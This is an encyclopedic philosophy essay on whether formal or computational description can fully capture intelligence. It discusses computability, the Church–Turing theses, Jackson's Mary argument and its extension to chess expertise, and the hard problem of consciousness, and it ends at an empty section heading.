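# Whether intelligence can be fully captured by formal or computational description

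## What it would mean to capture intelligence in a description

Whether a formal or computational description can fully capture intelligence is a question in the philosophy of mind that draws on logic, cognitive science and artificial intelligence. A formal description is written in a language with exact rules, such as a set of equations, an axiom system or a computer program. The 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College, which gave artificial intelligence its name, rested on the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe learning and every other part of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to simulate them, as Rapaport recounts in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022).

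Critics reply that a formal model, however complete, leaves out something essential. They often compare intelligence with colour vision, where a full account of wavelengths, receptors and nerve signals does not seem to tell a person who has never seen red what red looks like. Defenders answer that intelligence differs from the look of red because it consists in what a system does, so a complete account of that would omit nothing. Some of this disagreement concerns facts about minds and machines, but much of it arises because people use "capture" for several different achievements and "intelligence" sometimes for an ability and sometimes for a whole mental life.

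### Formal systems and computability

A formal system consists of symbols, rules for combining them into expressions, and rules for deriving new expressions from old ones. In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, the artificial intelligence pioneers Newell and Simon (1975) recall how logicians came to treat logic as a game with "meaningless tokens". The rules depend only on the shape and order of the symbols, so a person or a machine can apply them without knowing what the symbols stand for.

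*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) uses a simple device to show what a complete formal description can look like. A wheel clicks round a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it, and a lamp lights in one of the wheel's three positions. Two tables describe the device. One gives the next position for each combination of present position and lever setting, and the other gives the state of the lamp for each position. Anyone who knows the starting position and the lever settings can use the tables to work out everything the wheel and lamp will do. The tables leave out the metal of the wheel and the sound of the click, which don't matter for most purposes. The dispute about intelligence is largely about whether a description of a mind would leave out things that matter more.

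The standard model of a step-by-step procedure is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It has an unbounded tape of symbols and a control unit with a finite number of states. At each step the machine reads one symbol. That symbol and the current state determine what the machine writes, where it moves and which state it enters next. A universal Turing machine can read a description of any Turing machine from its tape and then do what that machine would do. Modern general-purpose computers work on the same principle, though with finite memory.

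A number or function is computable if some Turing machine can calculate it. Pi is computable because a machine can produce as many of its digits as anyone wants. Most real numbers are not computable, because all possible programs can be put in a numbered list, and Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that there are more real numbers than places in any such list. The best-known function that no Turing machine can compute is the halting function, which is 1 if a given machine eventually stops and 0 if it runs for ever.

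"Formal" is a wider term than "computational". The halting function, for example, can be defined exactly in one sentence, but no program can compute all its values. Similarly, someone could in principle write down exact laws for an intelligent system, but no computer could calculate what follows from them.

### Two Church–Turing claims

Writers often appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, but the name covers two different claims. The original thesis, which Alonzo Church and Turing proposed independently in the mid-1930s, concerns what logicians call effective methods. An effective method has a finite number of exact instructions and reaches its result in a finite number of steps. A person can follow it with only pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. According to the thesis, a Turing machine can carry out every such method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing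 Thesis* (1997) explains that "computer" was then the name of a human occupation, and that the thesis concerns what a human clerk could calculate with unlimited time and paper.

The evidence for this original claim is strong. Church's and Turing's definitions looked very different but turned out to define the same functions. Kurt Gödel found Church's proposal unsatisfactory but changed his mind after seeing Turing's analysis of what a person does when calculating. Turing still held that all arguments for the thesis are fundamentally appeals to intuition.

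The stronger claim is that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram published closely related claims in 1985, and many authors now speak of a "physical Church–Turing thesis". Wolpert's *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2024), for instance, uses it to connect physics with the theory of computation. The arguments of 1936 do not support the thesis, since they analyse only rule-following by people.

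An imaginary machine shows the gap between the two claims. Suppose a Turing machine takes one moment for its first step, half a moment for its second, a quarter for its third, and so on. Because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2, the machine completes infinitely many steps in two moments. To find out whether some other machine halts, it writes 0 on a chosen square and then imitates that machine. If the imitated machine stops, the accelerating machine replaces the 0 with a 1. After two moments the square holds the right answer, which no ordinary Turing machine could guarantee. Nothing in logic forbids such a device, so if it is impossible, it is impossible because of the laws of physics.

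According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is an open question whether the actual laws of nature allow only computable processes. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a system obeying the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation can start from computable conditions and then behave in a way that no Turing machine can approximate. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions can occur. Robin Gandy, however, argued in 1980 that a Turing machine can calculate the behaviour of any discrete, deterministic mechanism whose parts have a minimum size and whose signals travel at a limited speed. His argument does not cover continuous or random processes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson cautions in *Does fermion doubling make the universe not a computer?* that the failure of the first simulation method that comes to mind does not show that a piece of physics is uncomputable.

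Philosophers writing about brains have sometimes confused the two claims. In a 1992 book, John Searle wrote that a digital computer can simulate the brain, and presented this as a trivial consequence of Church's thesis. Church's 1936 thesis does not imply this. Concluding that a computer could match whatever a brain does requires empirical premises about how brains work and the physics they depend on, though these premises may well be true.

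### Five senses of capture

A description of intelligence can succeed in at least five ways. It may *predict* how an intelligent system behaves. It may *reproduce* the system's abilities when a machine runs it. The running machine may itself *be* intelligent. The description may *explain* intelligence to a reader, or *convey* what it is like to have that intelligence. A program written to capture a strong player's chess, for example, can succeed in some of these ways and fail in others.

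To predict her, the program must pick the move she will actually make, even when it is a blunder. One could test it on positions from her new games and count how often its choice matches hers.

To reproduce a chess player's ability, a program needs only to play as well as she does, even if it chooses different moves. This aim can conflict with the aim of predicting her moves. Chess programs now play far better than any human, and such a strong program may predict her moves poorly because it avoids her mistakes. The same contrast appears in a sample dialogue in Turing's 1950 paper. Asked for the sum of 34957 and 70764, the respondent pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing later says that a machine programmed to pass for a man would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose.

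Suppose next that the program beats the player in every game. One onlooker concludes that the program is intelligent, at least at chess, and another says that it only manipulates symbols and understands nothing. They disagree about what intelligence is, not about the moves, so more games will not settle the question.

For a description to explain intelligence, somebody must also learn something from it. Newell and Simon explain why chess takes intelligence. Checkmate is easy to recognize, but no known procedure directly produces winning moves. Players and programs must therefore generate possible moves and judge them by rough and often mistaken measures. For a system with limited resources, intelligence lies in "making wise choices of what to do next". A reader learns something from this account, although it is far too general to be used to play a game. A program made up of millions of numbers,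 adjusted by training over many games, might win every time, yet its readers would learn almost nothing from it. Turing foresaw such machines in 1950, when he wrote of engineers who build a machine that works but cannot satisfactorily describe how, because their method was "largely experimental".

Conveying concerns the player's point of view. There may be something it is like for her to see an attack open up, or to feel that her king is unsafe before she can say why. A description would capture her chess in this sense only if a reader who had never played could learn from it what these experiences are like.

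Success in one sense sometimes brings success in another. Turing pointed out that anyone with the full table for a machine like the clicking wheel can predict what it will do, and that a digital computer that does the same calculation quickly enough can stand in for the machine without an observer noticing. A program that can predict behaviour completely, in all circumstances and fast enough, can therefore reproduce it. But a program can reproduce an ability without predicting what a particular person will do, as the chess engine does. No similarly short argument shows that whatever reproduces intelligence is intelligent, or that explaining intelligence conveys it.

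The word "fully" raises the standard again. A chess program may do everything a human player does at the board but lack the player's other abilities. Newell and Simon aimed for "general intelligent action", by which they meant action with the same scope as human action. In any real situation, the system would behave in ways that suit its ends and adapt to the demands of its surroundings, within some limits of speed and complexity. A description that captures intelligence fully would have to succeed across that whole range.

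### Simulation, implementation and experience

A simulation is a computation that models a process without necessarily being an instance of it. A simulated storm, for example, is not wet. A physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure, so that its physical states cause one another in the pattern the program specifies. A weather-service computer therefore implements a program while simulating a storm.

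Philosophers have had trouble saying exactly when a physical system implements a computation. *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contrasts calculators, which compute, with rocks and raindrops, which do not. Most people would agree with the contrast, but the principle behind it is hard to state. Copeland (1996), in *What is computation?*, proposes that a device computes when a modelling relationship "of a certain kind" holds between the device and a formal specification of an algorithm and its supporting architecture. He regards the quoted phrase as the key issue. If any kind of relationship were allowed, an ingenious interpreter could match the states of almost any object to the steps of almost any program, and saying that a brain or a laptop implements a given computation would mean very little.

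Simulating some processes produces the real thing. Rapaport's example is a computer programmed to compose in the style of Bach, which really does write music, whatever the quality. Similarly, a checkmate on a screen is a real checkmate. A simulated storm is not a real storm, because a storm requires moving air and water, while a chess game requires only the right moves in the right order. The question is whether intelligence is more like a chess game or a storm in this respect.

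A functional property depends on what a thing does, meaning how its inputs, inner states and outputs depend on one another. If intelligence is such a property, a machine that implemented the right computation, with suitable connections to the world, would have intelligence and not merely model it, just as a chess program really plays chess. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, denies this for understanding because he holds that running a program is never sufficient for it.

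In this debate, "experience" means what it is like for someone to be in a mental state. Philosophers call its qualities, such as the look of red, qualia. Many people would call a system intelligent because it solves problems and learns, and would leave open whether it experiences anything. Others use "intelligence" more broadly. Rapaport prefers the term "cognition", and includes consciousness, emotion and sensation in it along with planning and problem solving. On the narrow use, a description could capture intelligence while leaving out experience, but on the broad use, any gap in the description of experience is also a gap in the description of intelligence. An argument that starts with the narrow use and ends with the broad one is therefore no longer about the same thing.

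### What the critics deny

The main critics in this debate are the philosophers Frank Jackson, John Searle and J. R. Lucas, the physicist Roger Penrose, and the researchers Iris van Rooij and Johannes Jaeger, each writing with co-authors. They reject different senses of capture.

| Critic | Sense denied | Ground in brief |
|---|---|---|
| Jackson | Convey | Someone who knew every physical fact about colour vision would still learn something on first seeing colour |
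| Searle | Be | Running a program does not suffice for understanding |
| Lucas and Penrose | Reproduce | Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit formal systems in a way that, they argue, does not limit human mathematicians |
| van Rooij and colleagues | Reproduce in practice, by learning from data | The learning problem is intractable: solvable in principle, but at an unavailable cost in time or memory |
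| Jaeger and colleagues | Reproduce completely, and be | No formal procedure settles what matters in a situation that has no fixed list of features |

Jackson's argument concerns colour, and applying it to intelligence takes a further step. The other critics address thought or understanding directly, but their positions differ. Searle can accept that a program might answer questions exactly as a person would, while Lucas and Penrose deny that any program could match human mathematicians. A machine that did match them would count against Lucas and Penrose but not against Searle.

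The distinctions in the table also affect what would settle the argument. Rapaport maintains that only a logical or mathematical proof could show that some part of cognition is not computable, and that no such proof has won general acceptance. This has force against those who deny reproduction in principle, because computability is a mathematical notion. It is much weaker against critics who deny being or conveying, because they could accept that every input–output function of the mind is computable and keep their objection.

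### Origins of the positive claim

The idea that reasoning is a kind of calculation is much older than computers. Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1655, "By reasoning I understand computation." Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who demonstrated a calculating machine in London and Paris in 1673, hoped to represent truths by numbers so that people who disagreed could calculate who was right. He intended the method for metaphysics and ethics as well as mathematics.

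In 1936, Church and Turing ended the most ambitious form of that hope by showing that no effective method can decide, for every formula of first-order logic (the logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not"), whether the formula is provable. So no mechanical procedure can settle every question. This does not refute Hobbes's claim, since human reasoners do not settle every question either.

Turing gave the claim about machines its modern form in 1950. He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss and replaced it with a game. In the first version, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which, while the man misleads him. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine replaced the man. In his later wording, the machine competes against a man and must answer as a man would. He predicted that in about fifty years a computer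 with about a billion binary digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

The game tests whether a machine can reproduce one broad human ability, conversation on any topic. Turing considered a good performance sufficient evidence of thinking but not a requirement, because he granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what people do. He also addressed the complaint that the game ignores inner life. Geoffrey Jefferson, a surgeon, had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing answered that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person, and that in everyday life we rely on conversation instead.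 This is a good reply about evidence, but it does not establish that thinking consists in the ability to converse. Turing himself allowed that consciousness involves a mystery, though he believed his question could be answered without solving it.

Newell and Simon turned the claim into a scientific hypothesis in their 1975 lecture. They define a physical symbol system as a machine that holds physical patterns, combines them into larger structures, and creates, copies, changes and destroys those structures over time. Its symbols designate things, meaning that the system can use a symbol to affect an object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can also carry out processes that its symbols designate, as a computer runs a stored program. Their physical symbol system hypothesis is that such a system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".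 "Necessary" means that any system with general intelligence will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system, and "sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough physical symbol system to show general intelligence.

Newell and Simon insisted that this was an empirical generalisation and could be false. Their evidence for sufficiency was two decades of working programs, including chess programs that had gone from barely playing legal chess to competing with serious amateurs. Their evidence for necessity was psychological research in which people thought aloud while solving problems and a program then modelled the steps. They also counted the lack of specific rival theories in their favour. This is the weakest part of the case, because a rival may not have been developed yet.

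Neural networks are a test case for Newell and Simon's claim that intelligence requires a symbol system. They learn by adjusting large arrays of numbers, most of which do not stand for anything an observer can readily name. If these numbers are not symbols in Newell and Simon's sense, an intelligent neural network would refute the claim. If they do count as symbols, the hypothesis is reduced to the much weaker statement that a digital machine can produce intelligent action. A neural network on a digital computer is still a program, so even if the symbolic hypothesis is false, the wider claim that some computation reproduces intelligence could still be true.

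## The colour argument and its extension to intelligence

The comparison between intelligence and colour vision comes from an older argument about experience. In 1925 the British philosopher C. D. Broad imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical skill who could perceive the structure of every atom. The archangel would know exactly what ammonia does to the lining of the nose and the nerves behind it. Broad claimed that the archangel still could not predict how ammonia smells without smelling it or being told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* describes several later cases of this kind, including a very influential one by the American philosopher Thomas Nagel.

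Nagel's 1974 essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" discusses how bats perceive by sonar. Any investigator can learn the physical facts about a bat's sonar, even one whose own senses are quite different. Nagel argued that someone who knew all these facts would still not know what it is like for the bat to perceive in this way. He concluded that nobody yet understands how physicalism, the doctrine that the world is entirely physical, could be true, but he did not conclude that it is false.

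### Mary in the black-and-white room

Frank Jackson did conclude in 1982 that physicalism is false, by what philosophers now call the knowledge argument. He imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and studies colour vision through a black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about what happens when people look at ripe tomatoes or the sky, down to how light of certain wavelengths on the retina leads someone to say "The sky is blue". Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something. Gertler (2005), in *The Knowledge Argument*, sets out the reasoning in seven steps, slightly reworded here:

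1. In the room, Mary knows all the physical facts about colour experience.
2. When she leaves, she learns something about colour experience.
3. If she learns something about it when she leaves, she did not know all the facts about it in the room.
4. So she did not know all the facts about it in the room (from 2 and 3).
5. So some facts about colour experience are not physical facts (from 1 and 4).
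6. If physicalism is true, all facts are physical facts.
7. So physicalism is false (from 5 and 6).

In step 1, Mary knows more than the word "physical" may suggest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* quotes a passage in which Jackson says she knows everything in completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and everything about causes and relations that follows from them, "including of course functional roles". So she knows what every state of the visual system does, as well as what it is made of.

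Jackson insisted that his case differs from Nagel's. As he read it, the bat example shows only that people cannot imagine what using sonar is like, which is compatible with physicalism. Mary's problem is that she cannot deduce what seeing red is like from her science. Gertler points out that the argument would survive even if Mary had a red experience in the room, perhaps by taking a hallucinogen, because she still could not work out from her science that people have this experience when they look at tomatoes rather than when they look at grass.

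Knut Nordby, a psychologist who specialised in colour vision and could see no colours at all, was a partial real-life counterpart to Mary. Most people share Jackson's judgement about her. In a survey by Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 82 per cent of respondents answered that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red. This is evidence that the judgement comes naturally, and physicalists have to account for it or show that it is mistaken.

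### Failing to convey and failing to be physical

People draw two different conclusions from Mary's story. The first is that even a complete description does not convey an experience to someone who has never had it. The second is that something non-physical exists. Someone can accept the first conclusion and reject the second.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with John, who is in Amsterdam but believes he is in Venice. He has also forgotten that he is John, so he may still know that John is in Amsterdam. When he finally realises "I am in Amsterdam", he gains knowledge, yet many philosophers would say he had not been missing any fact about where anyone was. If Mary is like John, she comes to know an old fact in a new way.

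The philosopher Owen Flanagan separates the two conclusions by distinguishing two kinds of physicalism. Metaphysical physicalism is the view that everything that exists is physical, and linguistic physicalism is the view that the languages of the physical sciences can express everything physical. Flanagan thinks the Mary case may refute linguistic physicalism while leaving metaphysical physicalism untouched. Linguistic physicalism is more relevant to what a formal description can capture, and a committed physicalist can give it up.

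To get from Mary's ignorance to a non-physical world, Jackson needed the further premise that if physicalism is true, a perfect reasoner could deduce every truth from the physical truths without making any more observations. His opponents replied that seeing red might be a brain process in the same way that water is H2O. On a widely held view, water could not have been anything else, but chemists still had to discover what it was. Jackson argued in 1995 that the water example supports him. Nobody can deduce that water covers most of the planet just from the fact that H2O does. But we can deduce it if we add that H2O fills the lakes, looks clear and does everything else that water does. He concluded that if physicalism is true, a rich enough physical account should also let us deduce the psychological one. Philosophers still disagree about this premise, including some who agree completely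 about what happens to Mary.

### A parallel case for intelligence

An argument of the same form about intelligence needs a scientist who knows every formal fact about intelligence but lacks it. Nobody could master that science without being intelligent, whereas Mary can do science without ever having seen colours. The scientist must therefore lack some particular form of intelligence. Suppose Nora has never played chess but knows every formal fact about how a grandmaster thinks, including a program whose states mirror the grandmaster's step by step. She then takes up chess and, after many years, plays and thinks as the grandmaster does.

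1. Before she plays, Nora knows every formal fact about the grandmaster's intelligence at chess.
2. When she comes to have this intelligence, she learns something about it.
3. If she learns something about it then, she did not know all the facts about it before.
4. So some facts about this intelligence are not formal facts.

This conclusion is easier to accept than Jackson's, because a formal description covers less than a physical one. Turing's tables for the clicking wheel left out the metal and the sound, and there is nothing mysterious about that. The conclusion counts against a complete formal description of intelligence only if the missing facts are part of what makes the grandmaster intelligent.

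Perhaps Nora learns what it is like to sense an attack coming. That experience goes with expert chess, but a defender of complete description can answer that it is distinct from the intelligence. The argument therefore needs an extra premise, that having such experiences is part of being intelligent or of understanding anything at all. Jackson needed no such premise, since nobody doubts that the look of red belongs to the experience of red.

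### Does understanding require experience?

In *No Qualia?*, the independent researcher Marco Masi (2024) defends the extra premise directly. He starts from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, which measures the amount of information in a message and deliberately ignores its meaning. Masi holds that symbols have no meaning until a mind receives them. He then discusses what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem, the question of how a machine's symbols can be about anything if the program connects them only to other symbols. Harnad proposes giving the machine senses and the ability to move, but Masi replies that cameras and limbs would only supply more numbers. He argues that people know what wetness is because they have felt it, and he cites Mary in support. He extends the point to abstract words such as "justice", which he thinks people grasp through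 a felt "perception of meaning". He concludes that artificial general intelligence, by which he means roughly a machine with human-like understanding, is impossible unless the machine is conscious.

Mary's case gives this conclusion little support. At most it shows that someone who has never seen colours lacks some knowledge about colour. It gives no reason to think that Mary fails to understand "justice", or even "retina". Masi himself grants that people born blind have an indirect understanding of talk about colour. His conclusion also depends partly on how he uses the term "general intelligence". He reserves it for systems with what he calls semantic awareness, an ability to reason that rests on genuine comprehension, and he takes comprehension to be conscious. Someone who uses "intelligence" to mean only the ability to reason can accept his usage without changing their own view.

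Masi's other evidence is mistakes by AI systems. A language model, asked which American states begin with K, lists Kansas and Kentucky twice. An image generator, told to leave the elephant out of the room, paints one. These examples and the studies Masi cites with them concern systems from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak support for a claim about what machines can ever do. The inference from them is also doubtful, because conscious people make absurd mistakes too. Masi mentions Oliver Sacks's neurological patients, one of whom mistook his wife for a hat, and answers that consciousness allows people to overcome such errors. He predicts that a machine without experience will sooner or later make a blunder that no conscious being would make. But he also suggests that a machine that passed a good enough test of meaning would give evidence of experience. No performance could then count against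 his view, because he takes failures as support for it and successes as signs of consciousness. His commentary, a preprint with no experiments of its own, states the position clearly but does little to establish it.

*The Gap between Intelligence and Mind*, by Xu, Zhan and Ren of Peking University, is more cautious. It imagines a woman called Ann in a room that lets information in but not out. A breeze makes her happy and an electric shock hurts her, but nobody outside can tell. Ann then gets a button that makes the room emit red light, which stops the shocks, and she learns to press it when she is in pain. Bob, in a similar room, has a button that emits green light. To outside observers, pain looks like a link from shocks to red light in Ann's room and from shocks to green light in Bob's. The paper concludes that no fixed link between stimulus and response can be the feeling itself.

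They instead define a feeling as a tendency to change the stimuli one receives. The agent responds to a stimulus *s* with *r* = *T*(*s*), where *T* represents the agent's thinking. The environment *E* then produces a new stimulus, *s′* = *E*(*r*). An agent with a feeling adjusts *T* to maximize some measure *D*(*s*, *s′*), which is the difference between the two stimuli for pain and their similarity for happiness. If the environment changes so that only a flashing light stops the shocks, an agent in pain will try to discover this, while a simple mechanism will keep emitting a steady light.

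Xu and colleagues claim only that behaviour that fits the definition is "positive evidence" of feeling. Even this seems generous, since a simple learning program that adjusts itself to keep a temperature reading down would qualify. Their paper reports no experiment, and its main value is the choice it sets out for researchers. People who build intelligent machines can ignore feeling if it has no effects, but if it has some hidden effect on human thought, a program that merely simulates feeling might fall short in untested situations. Xu and colleagues call this the hard problem of intelligence and leave it open. They also describe the laws of intelligence as completely objective, so they are not among those who hold that intelligence requires feeling.

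### What Mary gains, and what Nora gains

Most physicalists accept that something happens to Mary when she leaves the room, but they disagree about what. Their answers are not equally convincing when applied to Nora.

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis held that when Mary first sees red, she gains the ability to recognise, remember and imagine the experience, but learns no new fact. Gertler illustrates this with baseball, where a physicist can master all the facts about how to hit a curve ball without being able to hit one.

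There are good objections to this account of colour. Someone with no power to imagine colours would still know what green is like while staring at something green. Conversely, Earl Conee imagined Martha, who can picture any shade that lies between two shades she has seen. Once someone tells her that cherry red is midway between burgundy red and fire red, she has the ability to imagine cherry red, but she does not know what seeing it is like until she uses that ability. Gertler adds that Mary seems able to recognise red experiences *because* she knows what they are like, and if the knowledge explains the ability, the two cannot be the same thing.

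A thought experiment by Martine Nida-Rümelin also suggests that there are facts to learn. Marianna leaves a black-and-white environment for a place with coloured chairs and abstract paintings but no view of the sky. She sees blue, red, green and yellow there, and can wonder which of them matches the way the sky looks to other people. She gets the answer when she sees the sky, and because she could have guessed wrongly before, what she gains looks like knowledge of a fact.

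The ability reply works much better for intelligence than for colour. Most of what Nora gains over the years is ability, such as seeing promising moves quickly and judging positions well. We would not call a chess book incomplete because its readers were still beginners when they finished it. Apart from Nora's new abilities, all that remains is how it feels to use them, and the critic still needs the extra premise about experience to count this against the description.

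Conee himself held that Mary gains acquaintance with red. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to getting to know a city by visiting it rather than by learning more facts about it. Paul Churchland used a similar idea to argue that Jackson's reasoning would also refute dualism, because Mary would still lack acquaintance with red even if her lectures covered every non-physical fact as well. Jackson answered that someone who knew all the facts, physical and non-physical, would know what seeing red is like. This may seem to assume what he had to prove, though Gertler reports that many philosophers find it intuitive.

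The acquaintance reply also has a weakness. If "acquaintance" just means having the experience, everyone agrees that Mary has a new one, but this does not explain why she seems to learn something. If it means a kind of knowledge, that knowledge may well include the fact that red looks like *this*.

Everyone who thinks is acquainted with some thinking, but this acquaintance has little to do with thinking well. A poor chess player may be vividly aware of every step of her bad calculation. If a description of the grandmaster's play does not acquaint Nora with his thoughts, it fails to convey something to her, but it may still contain everything that makes his moves good.

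Brian Loar proposed that Mary gains a new concept of something she already knew about. People can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is one, although both are Venus. In the same way, Mary in her room has a scientific concept of a brain property, and when she sees red she acquires a second concept of the same property, which she applies by recognising the experience when she has it. She cannot work out from either concept that both pick out the same property. Gertler calls this the most widely accepted type of objection to the knowledge argument. It also explains why Jackson's reasoning looks convincing, since two unconnected concepts easily give the impression of two separate facts.

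Critics reply that the comparison with Venus works against Loar. We have two ideas of Venus because the planet has two properties, appearing in the morning and appearing in the evening. If Mary's new concept picks out the experience by a further property, the obvious candidate is how the experience feels, which is what the physicalist was trying to account for. Loar answers that the new concept needs no further property, since the brain property triggers it directly. Joseph Levine and others doubt that triggering alone can explain how fully a colour is present to the mind of someone who thinks about it. Derek Ball and Michael Tye object instead that Mary had the ordinary concept of red experience all along, because people can share a concept with their community while understanding it badly. Torin Alter, a leading defender of the knowledge argument, replies that she still had to leave the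 room to master it.

If Loar is right about colour, his account extends easily to Nora. She gains a way of thinking from the inside about states that her old description already covered. That description would then omit no fact about the grandmaster's intelligence, though it would still not convey what it is like to have it.

Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything if her knowledge were really complete. Suppose someone tries to trick her with a blue banana. Mary could observe her own brain, notice it reacting as brains react to blue, and reply that bananas are supposed to be yellow. Dennett thought people find it obvious that she learns something because they underestimate how much complete knowledge would include. The usual answer is that Mary might identify the colour correctly and still discover at that moment how it looks. Gertler argues that if Mary scans her own brain during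 a colour experience, this amounts to leaving the room, since it allows her to match the experience with the science. Gertler also reports the defenders' reply that we don't need to go through everything Mary knows to judge the case, as long as we understand what kind of facts she knows.

Daniel Stoljar has a more modest version of the doubt. He leaves open whether Mary could deduce what red looks like, but suggests that we may be ignorant of some physical facts from which she could, in which case our confidence that she could not is misplaced.

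Dennett's reply is strong when applied to intelligence. A complete formal description of the grandmaster's play includes a way of choosing moves. If Nora knew this description and had unlimited time and memory, she could work out the grandmaster's reply to any position without ever having touched a piece. Real readers could not do this because their memories are too small. Searle would object that working through a program is not understanding chess. If he is right, the description fails to supply understanding, but Nora's moves would still be as good as the grandmaster's.

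### Jackson's change of mind

In the late 1990s Jackson rejected his own argument and became a physicalist. He had come to accept representationalism, the view that the way an experience feels consists entirely in how it represents the world. Gertler gives the example of Joe looking at a ripe tomato. For a representationalist, the content of Joe's experience, roughly that something round and red is in front of him, fully captures how it feels. Mary can learn in her room what Joe's states represent, so in principle she can know everything about what the experience is like for him.

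Jackson combined this with the ability reply. People who resist that reply tend to say that Mary learns that seeing red is like *this*. Jackson thinks the word "this" refers to nothing here, so she must gain an ability instead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the step, since a representationalist could deny that she learns anything.

Defenders of the argument think it survives the loss of Jackson's support. Alter argues that it can be restated in representationalist terms without losing force, for example by asking whether Mary knows what it is like to represent something as red. Philosophers remain divided. Gertler wrote in 2005 that most of them ultimately reject the argument while a vocal minority accepts it, and that the materialists who reject it hardly agree on where it goes wrong. If Jackson's later view is correct, a complete description leaves nothing out even in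 the case of colour, so there is no gap to extend to intelligence.

### A test that colour does not allow

The analogy between colour and intelligence is weakest when someone runs the description. Reading a complete program for expert chess does not make anybody an expert, but a machine that runs the program may play expert chess, and anyone who knows the rules can check. There is no comparable check for the look of red. A machine built from a complete account of human colour vision would sort tomatoes from limes and call the tomatoes red, but people would still disagree about whether red looked like anything to it.

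The same difficulty arises between two people. Rapaport (2022), in *A Role for Qualia*, describes two drivers at a traffic light. Both call the top light red and say that it is about the colour of a fire engine and that the bottom light is about the colour of grass. It seems possible that one driver's experience of red is like the other's experience of green, or that one has no colour experience at all, without any difference in what they say or do. This leads Rapaport to three claims that cannot all be true: the mental is functional, qualia are mental, and qualia are not functional.

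It is hard to construct a similar puzzle for chess skill. If two players would choose the same move in every position, for the same reasons, and would learn the same lessons from every defeat, it makes no sense to suggest that one of them might secretly be bad at chess. Skill cannot vary while everything the player can do stays the same.

Some people, however, use "understanding" for something that behaviour may not reveal. In Searle's view, a machine that gives all the right answers may still understand nothing, much like the driver who says "red" and experiences nothing. The analogy with colour is good if intelligence means understanding in this sense, but poor if it means an ability.

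### Chalmers's division and Baetu's objection

The philosopher David Chalmers is one of the best-known defenders of a gap between physical description and experience, and has also worked on what it takes for a physical system to run a computation. In an essay excerpted in MIT's *David Chalmers, ‘The hard problem of consciousness’* (2016), he divides the problems of consciousness into easy and hard ones. The easy problems concern functions, meaning any causal role a system might play in producing behaviour. To explain how people report their own mental states, for instance, scientists need to find the mechanism that retrieves information about those states and makes it available for speech. They can describe this mechanism in terms of neurons or computation. Chalmers calls these problems easy only in a relative sense, since he expects the details to take a century or two.

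The hard problem is why any of this comes with experience. Chalmers argues that someone who accepts a full account of how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but complains that nobody has explained how it is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene". He sees no such mistake in accepting a full account of how the brain discriminates and reports colours and still asking why people experience them. He also appeals to zombies, imaginary beings that are identical to us atom for atom but have no experience. He doubts that any exist, but he finds no contradiction in the idea and infers that physics and neuroscience alone cannot explain why we are not zombies.

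Chalmers classes learning, perception, memory and language as functional. He holds that if a computational mechanism performs the function of learning, describing that mechanism explains learning. So although he thinks no physical account can explain the experience of red, he thinks computational accounts can fully explain most of what people ordinarily call intelligence. For anyone who accepts his division, the colour argument applies only to experience.

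Baetu (2023), in *The Problem of Hard and Easy Problems*, argues that the division between hard and easy problems does not hold up. He examines three ways Chalmers has drawn it. One relies on the claim that consciousness, unlike other things biologists and psychologists study, cannot be defined by a function. Baetu's counterexample is sunburn. The redness of burnt skin very probably has no function and is just a side effect of increased blood flow, yet the blood flow explains it.

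One can also draw the line by saying that we could explain all the functions that go with experience and still ask why experience goes with them. Baetu replies that such questions are common in science. In the 1960s, immunologists could explain some of the biological activities that accompany sunburn, such as protein production, but not why sunburn accompanied them. Later research showed that these activities help cause sunburn.

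Chalmers has also distinguished first-person data, which concern experience, from third-person data, which concern objective functioning. Baetu compares patients' ratings of their own pain, from 0 to 10, with clinicians' ratings of skin redness, made by eye on a four-point scale. Both depend on how something seems to the rater. Clinicians' ratings of redness agree with one another and with instruments, while ratings of pain agree much less. People could learn this only by comparing their reports, so Baetu infers that reasoning alone cannot establish which first-person data are purely subjective.

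He argues only that Chalmers has given us no way to tell in advance that science cannot explain consciousness, not that it can. The objection succeeds against the definition in terms of functions. It is less effective against another formulation in Chalmers's essay, that physical explanations deal only in structure and dynamics and can yield only more structure and dynamics. Red skin is not a counterexample to this formulation, because once we know how extra blood changes the light that skin reflects, the only thing left to explain is how the skin looks to someone, which is Mary's problem again.

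Baetu's criticism calls into question an assumption on each side of the argument about intelligence. Those who deny that intelligence can be completely described have assumed that no account of mechanisms can capture experience, while their opponents have assumed that learning and reasoning are separate from experience.

### If experience does some of the work

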